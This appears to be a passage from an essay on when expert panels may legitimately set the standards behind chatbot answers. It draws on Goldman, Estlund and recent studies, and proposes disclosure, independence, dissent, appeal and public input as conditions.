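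Even if a panel answers factual and value questions separately, the model may not keep the answers separate. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models 697 scenarios about pairs of people with identical qualifications but different demographics. The researchers asked the models who was likely to do better, for example in a job application, and who should do better.

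Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally much more often when deciding than when predicting, with an average difference of 0.55 between the two rates. GPT-5.5 treated them equally less often when deciding, with a difference of −0.14, but this rose to about zero when the researchers removed an instruction to choose one person. The researchers acknowledge that equal treatment is a disputed standard, since some theories of justice would favour the disadvantaged candidate.

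### Who counts as an expert

Developers often call people experts without saying why. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine learning papers with terms such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria for the label, including 29 for which the reviewers could not infer any. Most of the other papers relied on education, certification, profession or work experience. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

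Experts mostly supplied or checked information for systems that other people had planned. There were only four instances in which they helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it. Few of the papers mentioned pay.

People with formal qualifications can also lack relevant knowledge. Díaz and Smith describe a project in which social work students and local community members looked for social media posts that might predict violence. The community members recognised details about gangs that the students, despite their training, missed. Similarly, a person who has been through a mental health crisis may notice that a reply sounds dismissive when a clinician does not.

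The review searched only titles, so it covers only part of the field. Some chatbot panels have much clearer standards for choosing experts. PRBench, for example, published the minimum qualifications for its lawyers and finance experts. But even when the qualifications are precise, users still have to decide how far to trust the people who hold them.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting that definition. The table lists Goldman's five kinds of evidence and how far a chatbot user could apply each one to the panel behind an answer:

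| Evidence | What a chatbot user can do |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Ask for reasons, though the model writes them and no panel member checks them |
| Agreement from other experts | Ask another chatbot, usually without knowing whether it relies on the same sources |
| Credentials and other experts' assessments | Read a description of the panel, but seldom look up the person who judged a similar answer |
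| Interests and biases | See how the company makes money, but seldom what it paid the experts |
| Track record | Find out whether some advice was right, but not whose judgment led to it |

Goldman warns that laypeople struggle to judge experts by their arguments. They often cannot check the evidence, and an expert who answers every objection quickly may just be a skilled debater. Chatbots make this worse because they can produce fluent reasons for almost anything. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that showing a model's reasoning encourages people to think the model knows more than they do and to defer to it.

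Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a user thinks a symptom is equally likely to be serious or harmless, and consults a doctor who is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case. If the doctor calls it serious, the odds that it is serious become 4 to 1. If a second, independent doctor with the same record agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the second doctor always repeats the first one's opinion, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

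Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that agreement between experts who are not independent can sometimes count for more than Goldman allows. If one doctor always copies whichever colleague has the best record, her agreement with another doctor is some evidence that the other doctor is good. A chatbot user seldom knows enough to tell when such agreement counts. The three models that rated news outlets much as Media Bias/Fact Check did may not have given three independent opinions, because two of them sometimes cited that website.

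It is often much easier for laypeople to check an expert's interests than to detect a bias that a whole profession shares. On interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence of expertise, because laypeople can sometimes check a prediction they could not have made. Almost nobody can calculate whether Santa Fe will have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. Hospitals could check doctors' predictions about chest pain in this way, but no future event will show whether an answer about voter ID laws was neutral.

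*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more sceptical than Goldman about whether laypeople can justifiably decide which expert to believe. Even on Goldman's view, users can use little of this evidence to judge a chatbot's panel by themselves. Journalists, auditors and rival experts could do it for them if companies published enough information.

### Why being right does not make someone the boss

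The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls inferring such a right from expertise the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argues that even a doctor's right to treat a patient comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise.

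Estlund thinks a justification for authority must be acceptable from every point of view, including many mistaken ones, except those that are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race should rule others. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine would not justify forcing them to obey. Similarly, many reasonable people could doubt that a panel of former officials knows which answer on voter ID is neutral.

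In Estlund's account, authority depends partly on a procedure's tendency to reach correct decisions. A jury's verdict can bind a jailer even when it is wrong, because trials tend to find the truth and people with very different views can accept the procedure. A coin toss would treat defendants equally but give nobody a reason to respect the verdict. By analogy, a panel would need to set its standard through a reliable procedure that users with different values could accept.

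Estlund and the economist Bryan Caplan debated this in Cato Unbound in 2006. Estlund argued in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* that knowing more about economics does not entitle economists to extra votes. Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* that majorities boss people around too, and that doing so without knowing better is even more arrogant. In *On Bosses*, Estlund agreed that majorities boss people around and said that some bosses are legitimate, but not simply because they know best.

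Caplan's reply is a good reason not to let a public vote settle how often chest pain comes from the heart. It is a weaker defense of doctors' views on how much risk patients should accept, because having medical knowledge is not evidence that doctors know best about that.

Mulligan, who defends rule by knowledgeable people, objects that Estlund's test would rule out democracy and every other plausible political system. If he is right, a company that rejected expert panels for failing the test would have to reject the alternatives too. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the test does not block every argument for giving experts more power, but suggests another reason for caution, which is that the procedure can affect which options are available. Ordinary people with good options may choose imperfectly and still do better than experts who choose perfectly from poor ones.

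*Authority and Expertise* argues against general authority for experts without relying on Estlund's test. Citizens in a diverse society, it argues, either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to follow different ones, so no single expert gains authority over all of them. This argument is directly relevant to a chatbot that gives everyone the same default. Under the definition of intellectual authority used in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), who counts as an authority also depends on the person and what they want to find out. A panel of family doctors might be an authority on chest pain for most users, but not for a cardiologist.

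### Advice, choice and the need for a default

A company has a strong reply to Estlund. His argument concerns governments that can force people to obey, but a chatbot only gives advice. Users can ignore its advice to go to hospital, just as they could ignore a doctor or a newspaper columnist.

This reply makes the third premise easier to defend, but it works best when people know whose advice they are getting. Patients can ask a doctor about their training and why they recommend an operation. Chatbot users usually cannot tell which parts of an answer came from a panel, so their consent to rely on it is less informed. The reply also fails when a panel's standard leads a chatbot to refuse a request, because users cannot ignore a refusal the way they can ignore advice.

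The number of people affected also matters, because a panel's attitude to risk can affect far more people than an individual doctor's. Suppose 10 million people a year ask a chatbot about chest pain, and 2% of them have a risk that falls between the limits set by two equally competent panels. Choosing one panel over the other would change the advice given to 200,000 people a year.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) treats this kind of influence as a form of governing. Social media companies expanded people's access to information but still faced a crisis of trust, because the public questioned why a few firms should make the rules. Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean a widespread belief that power is being exercised rightfully. That differs from having the right to set a standard, since people can trust a bad panel or distrust a good one. Still, people have no sound basis for trusting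 or distrusting a panel if they cannot find out who set a rule or why.

Users who dislike one chatbot can also switch to another, which gives companies a reason to listen to them. This would be a good check on expert panels if chatbots followed different standards and published them. But competing companies can hire from the same pool of experts or train on the same public rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues did with HealthBench's, so a user who switches might still receive the same physicians' judgments. Users also cannot leave over a value judgment they do not know about.

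The most persuasive reply is that someone has to choose a default. A company that hired no experts would still release a model with habits from its training data, its contractors' ratings and its engineers' decisions. Asking users what they prefer can narrow the choice, but someone must still decide which questions to ask and what to do if a user does not answer. The influence of panel members' values on the result is therefore not, by itself, an objection to using a panel.

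But the need for a default does not entitle a company to choose it in secret or make it hard to change. Everyone benefits when a country makes all drivers keep to the same side of the road, but people do not need to share one attitude to financial risk. Where users can safely differ, a company needs a better reason to impose a default than to offer one.

### The case for a small, named panel

A small panel looks better when compared with the people who would otherwise do the job. Anonymous contractors may lack specialist knowledge, and nobody outside the company can check their records. Company staff work for the business that benefits from a good score. If nine specialists signed their verdicts, outsiders could check their qualifications, payments and past mistakes on behalf of ordinary users. Those checks would draw on most of the kinds of evidence Goldman describes.

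The members of a small panel can also meet, give reasons and write dissents, which would be difficult for thousands of contractors. They have careers outside the company and can resign publicly if it misuses their work. Adding many similar experts does little to improve accuracy, so the panel's small size is less of a disadvantage than it may seem.

These advantages depend on publishing the experts' verdicts and naming who gave each one. OpenAI named the members of its well-being council but did not publish the council's advice on adult mode, and Forum AI does not name the specialists who labelled answers.

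Anonymity may also help experts judge answers about abortion or a war more honestly, because angry readers cannot find them. A company could publish each expert's verdicts under a code and let an outside auditor check the experts' names and interests. OpenAI did part of this when it released HealthBench's grades under codes.

Company staff's one advantage over any panel is that their employer is responsible for the product. The arguments for a small panel support choosing a named panel over contractors or staff for questions that need specialist knowledge, and some would apply equally to a named panel of patients. None of these arguments shows that nine specialists should decide how much risk users accept.

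### What would make a panel's standard legitimate

The arguments so far suggest five conditions that a company could meet:

| Condition | Argument for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of members, payments, instructions and rules | Users need it to give informed consent, and outsiders need it to apply Goldman's tests | Pressure on members, and rubrics that developers can train models to satisfy |
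| Independence from the company | Financial interests can distort even sincere opinions | Fewer experienced candidates, and a need for outside funding |
| Published dissent | Experts who agree on the facts may weigh mistakes differently | Longer and less decisive advice |
| Appeal | Panels make mistakes that the people affected may notice first | Staff time, and campaigns by organised groups |
| Public input on value judgments | Expertise alone does not entitle anyone to choose other people's values | Expensive surveys, and a risk that majorities override minorities |

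Disclosure is the natural first condition because the others do little good if nobody can check them. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the exact questions they asked labellers, since asking for facts and asking for a judgment can produce different models. Rudner would add the value judgments behind the answers. He argued that scientists become more objective by being precise about such judgments, not by pretending to avoid them. Companies could publish the rules and still keep some test questions private to stop developers training on them. Medical regulators' recommendations on disclosure would largely require publishing the rules.

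Independence is harder to achieve. A company could pay a university or medical society to choose the panel, but that institution might still want its contract renewed. That incentive would be weaker if several companies paid into a shared fund and none controlled appointments. However, the companies would then be more likely to all use the same experts, leaving users with less choice.

Publishing a panel's dissent is most useful when the disagreement would change what a user does. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may produce "polished reconciliations where genuine disagreement remains". A chatbot could instead report how the panel split and explain each group's concerns. But for a user with obvious signs of a heart attack, that detail could cause a dangerous delay. A company could avoid this by putting urgent advice first and keeping the full record of dissent elsewhere.

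People could appeal the rules instead of individual answers, which would make appeals more practical for a product with hundreds of millions of users. One successful appeal against the HealthBench criterion that penalised good first-aid instructions could improve every later model trained on it. Abiri recommends impartial reviewers, published deadlines and remedies that correct the rule as well as the result. Reviewers would need a way to sort complaints, because a group that dislikes an accurate answer could submit thousands.

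Public input matters most for the choices that expertise cannot settle, such as how many needless hospital visits are worth one heart attack caught in time. The surveys by OpenAI and others show that companies can collect such views, though doing so is expensive. For factual criteria, requiring public input would add cost and might make the standard less accurate.

A company could meet all five conditions and still face Estlund's question about who put it in charge. Abiri raises the same problem with Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts. The board's published reasons can make those decisions less arbitrary, but they cannot justify Meta having so much power over public debate. Abiri would have institutions that the public already recognises make the important rules. A health regulator could, for example, set the level of risk at which chatbots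 must recommend emergency care. Giving a government the same power over political answers would be more dangerous, because officials would set the standard for criticism of themselves.
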